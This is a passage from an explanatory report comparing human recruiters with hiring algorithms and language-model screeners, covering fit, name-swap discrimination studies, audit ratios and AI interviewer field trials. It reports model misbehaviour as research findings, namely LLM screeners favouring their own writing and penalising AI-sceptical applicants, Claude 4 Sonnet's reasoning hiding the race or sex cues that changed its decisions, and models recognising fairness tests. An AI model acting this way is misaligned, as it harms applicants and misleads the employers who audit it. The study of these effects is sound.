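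Fit with the organisation predicts performance much less well. Arthur, Bell and colleagues give a higher estimate of 0.15 in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, still below the 0.19 for an unstructured interview. At 0.15, the better-fitting of two randomly chosen people would be the better worker about 55% of the time. Their estimate for how well fit predicts staying with the organisation is higher, at 0.24, but it is based on eight samples. In some workplaces, either relationship may be zero.

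These studies also measured the fit of employees, not interviewers' impressions of applicants. Employees' own sense of fitting the organisation correlates at 0.56 with their satisfaction. The correlation drops to 0.29 when researchers calculate fit by comparing employees' accounts of themselves with other people's accounts of the organisation. An interviewer can't know how an applicant will feel after a year in the job. In Kristof-Brown and colleagues' data, job offers correlate at 0.50 with perceived fit, but at only 0.03 with fit calculated from separate descriptions of applicant and organisation. Interviewers therefore seem to act on an impression that has little to do with any measurable fit.

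Arthur and colleagues argue that once an employer uses fit to choose staff, fit is a test and must meet the same standards as any other. The federal Uniform Guidelines allow employers to validate a test against job performance or length of service, but they don't list satisfaction. An employer whose fit questionnaire turned away more applicants from one group would struggle to defend it by showing that those hired were happy. OPM's *Job-Fit Measures*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, recommends giving such measures early so that applicants can withdraw if the job doesn't suit them. It calls research on using them to screen people out "still in its infancy".

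So an employer has some reason to look for shared values, particularly if early departures are expensive. These findings don't support choosing people by their hobbies, which the studies didn't test.

### How pymetrics turned resemblance into a score

A hiring model can score applicants higher for resembling current employees even when "fit" is not an explicit criterion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from December 2018 to December 2022, describes how the vendor pymetrics built its models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to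 use.

The model then learned to tell the two sets apart. Let $f_1(x)$ be how common a pattern of play $x$ is among the chosen employees, and $f_0(x)$ how common it is in the database. If both sets carry equal weight, a well-fitted model gives the score

$$p(x) = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_1(x)+f_0(x)}.$$

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model recommends applicants whose pattern of play is more common among the employees than in the database. Suppose 80% of a retailer's chosen sales staff play cautiously, compared with 50% of the database. A cautious applicant scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and passes, while a bold one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, and fails.

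This calculation doesn't use sales figures. If the retailer's bold staff sell just as much as the cautious ones, the model can't reflect that, because both count equally as positive examples. Using only the best staff as examples doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of the worst staff are cautious too, caution doesn't explain who sells well, but the model still favors it because it is more common among the staff than in the database. To learn what makes a good salesperson, the model would have to compare good ones with bad ones.

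A model can select for one kind of similarity to current staff and weaken another. Fortune's *A.I. is transforming the job interview*, published in February 2020, describes how Kraft Heinz used pymetrics games for a European trainee programme that drew 12,000 applications for 40 to 50 places. The games compared applicants with 250 of the company's top performers. After Kraft Heinz adopted them, the share of trainees with business degrees fell from about 70% to about half, and around 40% had engineering degrees. Its recruiters had tended to scan CVs for top universities, which the games didn't take into account. However, the company may have changed other things at the same time, and it hadn't yet seen the trainees' performance reviews.

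### Tools that make fit the target

Some vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed in 2019 openly looked for applicants who would fit a particular team. Their list includes Teamscope and Good&Co, which both used questionnaires. Good&Co could build its assessment from a client's own employee data, while Teamscope could adapt its assessment to a client without such data.

Someone has to decide which kind of fit a team needs, because data on its members' personalities can't settle that question. If all five members are cautious planners, a tool that rewards similarity will recommend a sixth, while one that looks for gaps will recommend an improviser. The two tools could rank the applicants in opposite orders even if they used the same questionnaire and the same answers.

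Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studies automation in hiring, argues against subjective targets such as "cultural fit", as Raghavan and colleagues report. A model that predicts fit needs examples of people who fit, and somebody has to label them. If a vendor had asked the people Rivera interviewed to do this, a model trained on one firm's labels would have scored candidates higher for playing lacrosse, while a model trained on another's would have scored them lower. Either model might have predicted its own firm's labels accurately, but those labels would not have measured how good anyone was at the job.

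### LLM screeners that prefer their own writing

LLM screeners can favour a new kind of similarity, between an applicant's text and the model's own. Applicants increasingly use LLMs to write their CVs and cover letters, so a screener may judge text that the same model wrote.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written by people before AI writing tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, the bias of the larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. A bias of 82% means that a model picks its own summary about 91 times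 in 100. Three of the models also preferred their own summaries when human judges thought the human one was better.

In simulated hiring rounds, a language model chose four of ten CVs for interview. Half the CVs had summaries written by humans, and half had summaries written by the model itself. CVs with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The preference was weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own summaries with another model's. GPT-4o, for instance, tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

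The models in the paired comparisons saw only the summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect on real applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rest of the application matters. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the results from 1 to 10. The most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the evaluators saw only the letters, but the largest advantage fell to 0.12 when they also saw the CVs. One model still favoured its own letters by 0.22 points, and another showed almost no self-preference.

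The evaluators also largely agreed about which letters were best. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones used a model whose letters the evaluators rated highly. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places as a result, in addition to a similar number displaced by ordinary noise in the scores. An applicant who can't pay for a better model may never learn why she was rejected.

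Researchers disagree about how far this reflects models' preference for their own writing. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own text. Pagan and colleagues find that measurable features of style, such as readability and closeness to the job advert, explain nearly all the differences between writers. Both could be right, since a model might recognise its own text by its style. The evidence on style fits Privacy International's finding that two hiring platforms favoured CVs that ChatGPT had written using the job advert.

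The nearest human parallel comes from the consultants Rivera studied, where one director said that interviewers who were quick at mathematics wanted applicants who were too, while intuitive interviewers wanted intuitive applicants. The parallel is imperfect, because those interviewers were at least responding to how the applicant thought, and no recruiter has drafted thousands of applicants' CVs and then judged them without remembering that she wrote them.

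LLMs can also reward shared attitudes. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 real CVs to change only the applicant's stance on AI. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions. All seven models tested preferred a version in which the applicant used AI without taking sides. Even a version that never mentioned AI beat the sceptical one. These preferences were small compared with the effect of real differences in qualifications, but an employer could end up with fewer staff who check AI output carefully, without ever having decided to hire fewer of them.

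### Removing a preference and spreading one

Supporters of hiring algorithms rightly point out that an employer can inspect an idea of fit written into software, test it on invented applicants and remove it. An employer can't do that with an interviewer's feeling of chemistry. Software that never sees applicants' hobbies can't reward someone for playing squash, but an interviewer told to ignore squash may still be swayed by an enjoyable conversation about it.

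The preference is easier to remove from some tools than others. An employer can easily delete a question about hobbies. But a pymetrics model learned to recognise resemblance to current staff, so the employer would need a new target variable and good performance data to train a replacement. Nobody at the employer wrote down an LLM screener's preference, and finding it takes an experiment. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's bias fell only from 82% to 61%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better for both, reducing GPT-4o's bias to 30% and Llama's to 23%.

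Employers can also write down and revise the criteria their interviewers use. The firms Rivera studied had already listed fit as an official criterion, so they could have removed it or defined it as a way of working. Interviewers might have kept using it privately, but the consultancies' experience suggests that an exercise relevant to the job would have made it count for less.

A written preference has the drawback of applying to every applicant. At the firms Rivera studied, an applicant needed an interviewer who would argue for her in the final discussion, and interviewers' tastes differed. One soft-spoken banker championed a shy candidate who lacked the preppy manner that many of his colleagues wanted, and the candidate got the job. Suppose a quarter of a firm's interviewers would support such a candidate, and he meets four interviewers chosen at random. The chance that he meets at least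 one supporter is $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. A fixed model that scores resemblance to the firm's typical staff would reject him every time.

The same variation can hurt an applicant who meets the wrong interviewer, so it isn't always a reason to prefer people. Applying a written rule to everyone is fair and useful when the rule is that a nurse must be able to work nights. But if applicants must resemble 50 people the employer happened to choose, consistency only makes it harder for those who don't to get hired. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company, so the same standard of resemblance could decide a person's applications to several firms.

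## Racial and gender discrimination measured with matched applications

Subjective ratings, skewed records and a preference for fit do much of their harm by leading employers to treat equally qualified applicants differently. Matched-application studies measure that difference directly, whatever its cause. Economists have run these studies on employers for decades, and researchers have now given very similar applications to language models, so results for people and software are unusually easy to compare.

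### Racial gaps among employers

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs in reply to 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They randomly gave each CV a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports that CVs with White names got 50% more callbacks. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* gives the rates as one callback per 10 or so CVs for applicants with White names and one per 15 or so for those with African-American names. The gap was much the same across occupations, industries and sizes of employer. A stronger CV also helped applicants with White names more than those with African-American names.

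Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a far larger version before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

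Applications with white names therefore got 9% more contacts in this study, compared with 50% more in the earlier one. Most of this drop comes from the higher overall contact rate, which was nearly three times that of the 2004 study. In percentage points, the gap shrank only from about 3.2 to 2.1, and two other recent studies that Kline and colleagues cite found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6. Very large companies may also discriminate less than others.

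*Do black lives matter to employers?* cites a meta-analysis of such experiments by Quillian and colleagues, in which White applicants got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants on average, and the US gap didn't change between 1989 and 2015. The paper also reports a new experiment in Boston and Philadelphia, with applicants who had worked in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, employers responded to 24.5% of White applicants and 17.9% of Black ones, almost the same ratio as in the meta-analysis.

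### A few employers account for much of the gap

The racial gap varies widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that it has a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. Car dealers and related businesses, general retailers and restaurants were overrepresented among the 23.

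A vendor can't use the national average gap to show that its tool would improve on a particular employer's recruiters. A tool with no gap would be a real improvement at a company one standard deviation above the average, where the gap is about 4 points, but it would have almost nothing to correct at a company one standard deviation below, where the gap is close to zero.

Employers might be able to reduce discrimination without software, by changing who handles applications. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than those where each branch made its own calls, though this is only a correlation.

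Kline and colleagues applied through companies' online portals, some of which may have screened applications automatically, so the process they tested may not have been purely human. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that run these portals, so the researchers doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between employers. Where a company required a personality test, they filled in answers that would pass, so the study can't detect any discrimination caused by the tests.

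### Gender gaps depend on the job

On average, the 108 companies contacted men and women equally often. But the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, larger than that of the racial gap, because some employers favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing shops tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to prefer men. A Black name also reduced women's contact rate by 1.4 points more than men's.

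A reanalysis of more than 70 experiments in over 26 countries, described in *Gender equity in hiring*, found a similar split. Women could be at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations, which tend to pay more, and had an advantage in female-dominated ones. In some places the disadvantage seems to have disappeared. The Swedish experiments in *Gender discrimination in hiring* found no gap in male-dominated or mixed occupations, but in female-dominated ones women got 52% more positive responses than men.

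*Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* cites experiments by Williams and Ceci in which academics preferred women to equally competent men for professorships in science, where many people would expect bias against women. The academics rated descriptions of candidates and weren't filling a real post, so the result is weaker evidence than a callback study. Still, a vendor who assumes that recruiters discriminate against women will be wrong about some jobs, including some where recruiters favor women.

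### Fourteen language models in the same experiment

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' design to language models. They took 6,006 real entry-level vacancies, chosen to match the mix of large firms in the original, and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The researchers ran the resulting 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models. They showed the model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They turned off the setting that adds randomness to the answers.

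GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 models released from 2024 on did so to a statistically significant degree. Nine of them favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. For gender the researchers ran 48,048 pairs through each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. Eight of the models illustrate the range:

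| Model | Released | Profiles advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs where the answer differed by race of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men | 6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | none clear | 5.80 for women | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 15% |
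| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | none clear | 0.68 for women | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | none clear | none clear | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 6% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts of pairs, shows that a model can be sensitive to names without favouring a group. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 12% of pairs, but it favoured the White name 1,382 times and the Black name 1,421 times, leaving almost no gap. Gemma 4 had a clearer preference but changed its answer much less often. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model's answers can vary slightly even with the randomness turned off. Nearly equal totals don't help an applicant whom GPT-oss-120b rejects under one name but would have advanced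 under another.

Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points and attribute to Kline and colleagues. In the original paper, the 1.6-point gap is for one reference type of applicant, a man aged 40 or under with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his CV. The right comparison is the paper's headline figure, an average gap of 2.1 points among employers, and GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was the same size.

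The paper also presents the results as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the earlier generation, and it advanced an unusually high 91% of profiles. The share of profiles a model advanced wasn't always stable, either. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same instruction. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

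### Did later training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested this more directly in *Monocultural Biases* by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. They asked each version to choose between two applicants for a vacancy, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year.

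The post-trained models tended to prefer Black and female applicants. On average, post-training moved the models about 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but without Gemma 3 and Granite 4 the average shift was close to zero. Gemma 3 went from a gap of 7.1 points against Black applicants to almost none, and Granite 4 from 6.5 points against to 1 point in favour. So post-training can remove a large racial bias, but it doesn't reliably push models towards Black applicants.

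Post-training's most consistent effect was on age. It made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and afterwards all ten chose younger ones more often, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Kline and colleagues found an age penalty of only 0.6 points among employers, though the numbers aren't directly comparable, because choosing one of two applicants is a different task from deciding whether to call someone. New York's bias audits require tests only for race and sex, and a vendor that tests for nothing else wouldn't discover a bias against older people.

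### From percentage points to impact ratios

Most of these studies report gaps in percentage points, while US bias audits use impact ratios. If employers contact 25% of White applicants and 23% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is

$$\frac{23}{25} = 1 - \frac{25-23}{25} = 0.92.$$

This ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. With a White contact rate of 25%, an employer would fail only if its Black contact rate fell below 20%. An employer that discriminated as much as the average Kline and colleagues measured would therefore pass the four-fifths rule.

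The middle expression shows why the same gap in points can produce very different ratios: what counts is the gap relative to the higher rate. The rates for the two models here are approximate:

| Test | Favoured group | Other group | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Employers in Boston and Philadelphia | 24.5% | 17.9% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
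| Employers, Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 92% | 90% | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 28% | 22% | 5.8 | 0.79 |

Claude 3 Haiku narrowly fails the rule, with men at a disadvantage. GPT-3.5-turbo passes easily, though its ratio of 0.98 makes the disparity look smaller than it is. Because the model advanced nearly everyone, a gap of two percentage points meant that it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones. Among the employers Kline and colleagues studied, the same gap meant about 3% more rejections.

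An employer can pass the four-fifths rule and still treat applicants unequally in a way that is unlawful. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act if its decision to contact someone depends on perceived race or sex. The same reasoning would apply to an employer whose software favours Black or female applicants.

A gap of this size is also hard for an employer to find in its own records. The employer would need about 7,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 25% and 23%. Testing a model for such a gap takes only a list of names and some computing time.

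### Why other tests of models disagree

Many other researchers have tested language models by swapping the names on applications, and their results differ. Some of the disagreement comes from the type of model. Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by how close they are to a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Vendors may use embedding models or chatbots that have been through post-training. Findings about one kind are weak evidence about the other, because embedding models don't answer questions.

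The results also depend on the task, even with the same model. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini advanced women more often than men. When Keita and colleagues had it and four other models estimate a salary for each applicant, all five gave higher estimates for men, by 1% to 2.8%. This is possibly because a salary estimate partly reflects the fact that men earn more, while a yes-or-no decision is a judgement of the applicant.

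The applications differed in more than names. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 CVs and made 12 versions of each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, title and pronouns, added a line about affiliations, and described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they gave men and women identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gender gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

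Changing the prompt can matter even more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap with a simple screening prompt that told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured them by only 0.37 points in Gao and colleagues' test, where the prompt named the company but didn't describe its culture.

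The gap barely changed when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

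They had more success changing the models from inside. As a model reads an application, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Let $v$ be one such list, and let $u$ be the direction, of length 1, in which the lists for Black and White applicants differ on average. The researchers replaced $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same neutral value in that direction, and they did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. But this requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a vendor that runs an open model could do it, while an employer that pays for a commercial chatbot can't.

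More recent models may be less sensitive. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four at a time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant gap in any of the 36 they had planned. For shortlisting, any average difference between Black and White names was probably no more than half a point in either direction. However, the hiring test used only 12 basic profiles and short prompts, without the kind of company detail that had produced gaps in older models.

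Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first in a group of four raised an applicant's rank by about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. When all four profiles were identical except for names of different races, the models always ranked them equal. When the researchers asked directly what the request was for, the answer was usually a fairness or bias test. The models also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were suppressing a preference. But an employer can't learn much from a test with such an obvious right answer, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applicants of different quality.

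The evidence favors vendors in simple name tests, where several recent models show smaller racial gaps than the average large US employer. It doesn't support a general claim that language models are fairer than recruiters, because a few lines of company background can create a gap several times as large as the human average.

### Names, one-word answers and bare models

A name is only one cue to a person's race or sex. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of race and sex. They studied language models' medical, legal and salary advice, not hiring. When only the name differed, the models treated Black and White users almost the same. Dialect and explicit statements often produced a gap, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice the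 direction of that gap depended on the cue.

CVs contain cues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mainly White university. The open models they tested favoured applicants from the Black colleges, so deleting names may not stop a model from responding to race. Experiments on employers that vary only names can also miss discrimination, since a recruiter who treats Lakisha and Emily alike on paper may still treat them differently when they meet.

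Measuring only yes-or-no decisions also misses much of what LLMs do in hiring, since many write summaries for someone else to read. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million CV summaries by four models and found that the facts stayed largely the same when the name changed. The words of praise or doubt varied slightly, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring round, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently hurting one group, so a standard audit of average gaps might miss it.

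The largest limitation is that Kline and colleagues tested companies' actual hiring processes, while Gao and colleagues tested models on their own. The models' prompts gave the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy, but no duties or requirements. A real product would normally have the full advert, the employer's criteria and a cut-off, and a recruiter might review the result. Any of these differences could widen or narrow the gap.

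*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where the researchers work. The model scored 10,800 invented software developers against 16 project descriptions, in French. On average, names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made very little difference to the score. But the model gave skills and experience different weight depending on the group, much as employers in 2001 had rewarded a better CV more when the applicant's name sounded White.

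ManpowerGroup staff took a similar approach in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). They built a typical system for ranking job candidates and tested it with 100 invented candidates and nine changes to each. The resulting changes in scores stayed within the limits the team had set. The test covered sex, age, place of residence, language and disability, but not race, for which the evidence of discrimination by US employers is strongest.

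## Field studies that set tools against recruiters

A name test can show whether a model treats equally qualified applicants alike, but it can't show how well they would do the job, because nobody is hired. Researchers need real vacancies and a record of how the people chosen fared to find out whether a tool helps an employer choose better staff than its recruiters do. Few studies have both, and those that do test different things. In some the software scores applicants, in others it only interviews them, and in nearly all a person makes the final decision.

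### Three earlier comparisons

The oldest evidence concerns Akhtar's claim that a formula combines information about an applicant better than an expert's overall judgement. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared the two. The formulas predicted job performance with an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the experts, even though the experts often knew the job and the organisation well. This supports the claim, though the formulas often used ratings that people had given.

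*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who could overrule a test. Fifteen firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs introduced the test at different times. It rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers saw the rating before choosing whom to hire. After the test was introduced, new hires stayed about 15% longer. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

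The exceptions weren't random, so managers who often overruled the test may also have run workplaces that people wanted to leave. However, green applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants she had preferred. An unpleasant workplace can't easily explain that difference, since both groups worked in the same place.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment on CV screening for white-collar jobs. Cowgill used a model to score the applications and randomly varied whether the applicants it rated highly went straight to an interview or through the usual human screening. Interviewers then decided on offers. Candidates the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more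 productive. Many had no elite degree or employee referral, and recruiters tended to overlook such applicants.

This is surprising, because the model had learned from records that recruiters' preferences had shaped. Cowgill attributes it to the recruiters' inconsistency. For example, a recruiter might have 1,000 applicants from little-known colleges, 30% of whom would pass an interview. If she lets 5% through because she is in a generous mood, the records will contain 50 interviews and about 15 passes, enough for a model that predicts interview results to learn that these applicants are worth meeting. If she lets only 0.5% through, the records will contain five interviews, and one or two passes are very little evidence.

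On this account, a model can remove a past bias only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will preserve the bias or make it worse. The example also assumes that interviewers judged these applicants fairly and that the recruiter's generous moods were unrelated to how promising the applicants were. Noise, which vendors count among recruiters' faults, probably allowed the model in Cowgill's experiment to improve on the recruiters.

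### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

More recent experiments use software to question applicants. For the largest, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human one, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

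The AI interviewer was a language model with a synthetic voice. It told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters, with questions about location, working hours, experience and career goals. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical test. For both AI and human interviews, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

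The firm's recruiters didn't expect much from the AI. Asked to predict the results, 48% thought that applicants it interviewed would be less likely to stay in the job, and 13% thought they would be more likely to. The results went the other way:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
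| Applicants still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |
| People who started and were still there after a month | 82% | 82% | none |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, helps explain the gain in retention. The share of applicants still employed after a month is the product of three rates: offers per applicant, starts per offer, and people who stayed per start. Dividing the AI group's rates by the human group's gives

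$$1.12 \times 1.05 \times 1.00 \approx 1.17.$$

Most of the gain comes from extra offers, and the rest from more people starting work after getting one. Among those who started, people from the two groups were equally likely to last a month. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in staying among people who accepted an offer and started, but in the 2025 paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

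The equal rates are still evidence in the AI's favour, because the extra hires would probably have left sooner if recruiters had merely lowered their standards for applicants the AI interviewed. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) confirms the 12% rise in offers and the gains in job starts and retention, and finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI probably did well because it kept to the guide. Its median interview covered nine of the 14 possible topics, compared with five for the recruiters, who more often stopped early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement. The revised paper attributes the advantage to consistency, because the AI reduced the variation between interviewers while still responding to individual answers. An employer whose recruiters already asked every question on the guide might therefore gain less from the AI.

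The experiment also changed who made the hiring decision. In the human group, the recruiter who conducted the interview made it, while in the AI group, a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant decided using a recording and a transcript. Recruiters in the AI group gave the interview less weight and the language test more. With other factors held constant, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI one. Some of the benefit might come from separating the two roles, which a firm could do without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

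### How applicants reacted to the AI

About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed. Applicants accepted job offers at similar rates, 92% after an AI interview and 94% after a human one. In a survey with a 14% response rate, the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm, though applicants found the AI less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, 3.3% against 6.0%, but the 6.0% represents only about 20 people.

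Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, since they could do the AI interview as soon as they got the invitation. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so employers can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment. In the model, firms that take the choice into account hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment.

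The AI interviews didn't speed up hiring. They took place sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them, and the median time from application to first day at work was 22 days, compared with 19 for human interviews. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview could cost less or more than a recruiter's, at between $1.30 and $3.03 depending on the vendor's price, compared with about $2.48 for a recruiter at local wages.

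PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG as chief AI economist.

### AI interviews for software jobs

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that conducts AI interviews. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. The AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and produces a report that rates each of the candidate's skills. In both experiments, recruiters drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager then conducted the final interviews without knowing which method had put each candidate on it. The outcome was whether the manager passed the candidate.

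The first experiment tested whether the report helps recruiters choose from a given pool. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but recruiters saw the reports for only half of them. About 46% of the people shortlisted with the report passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

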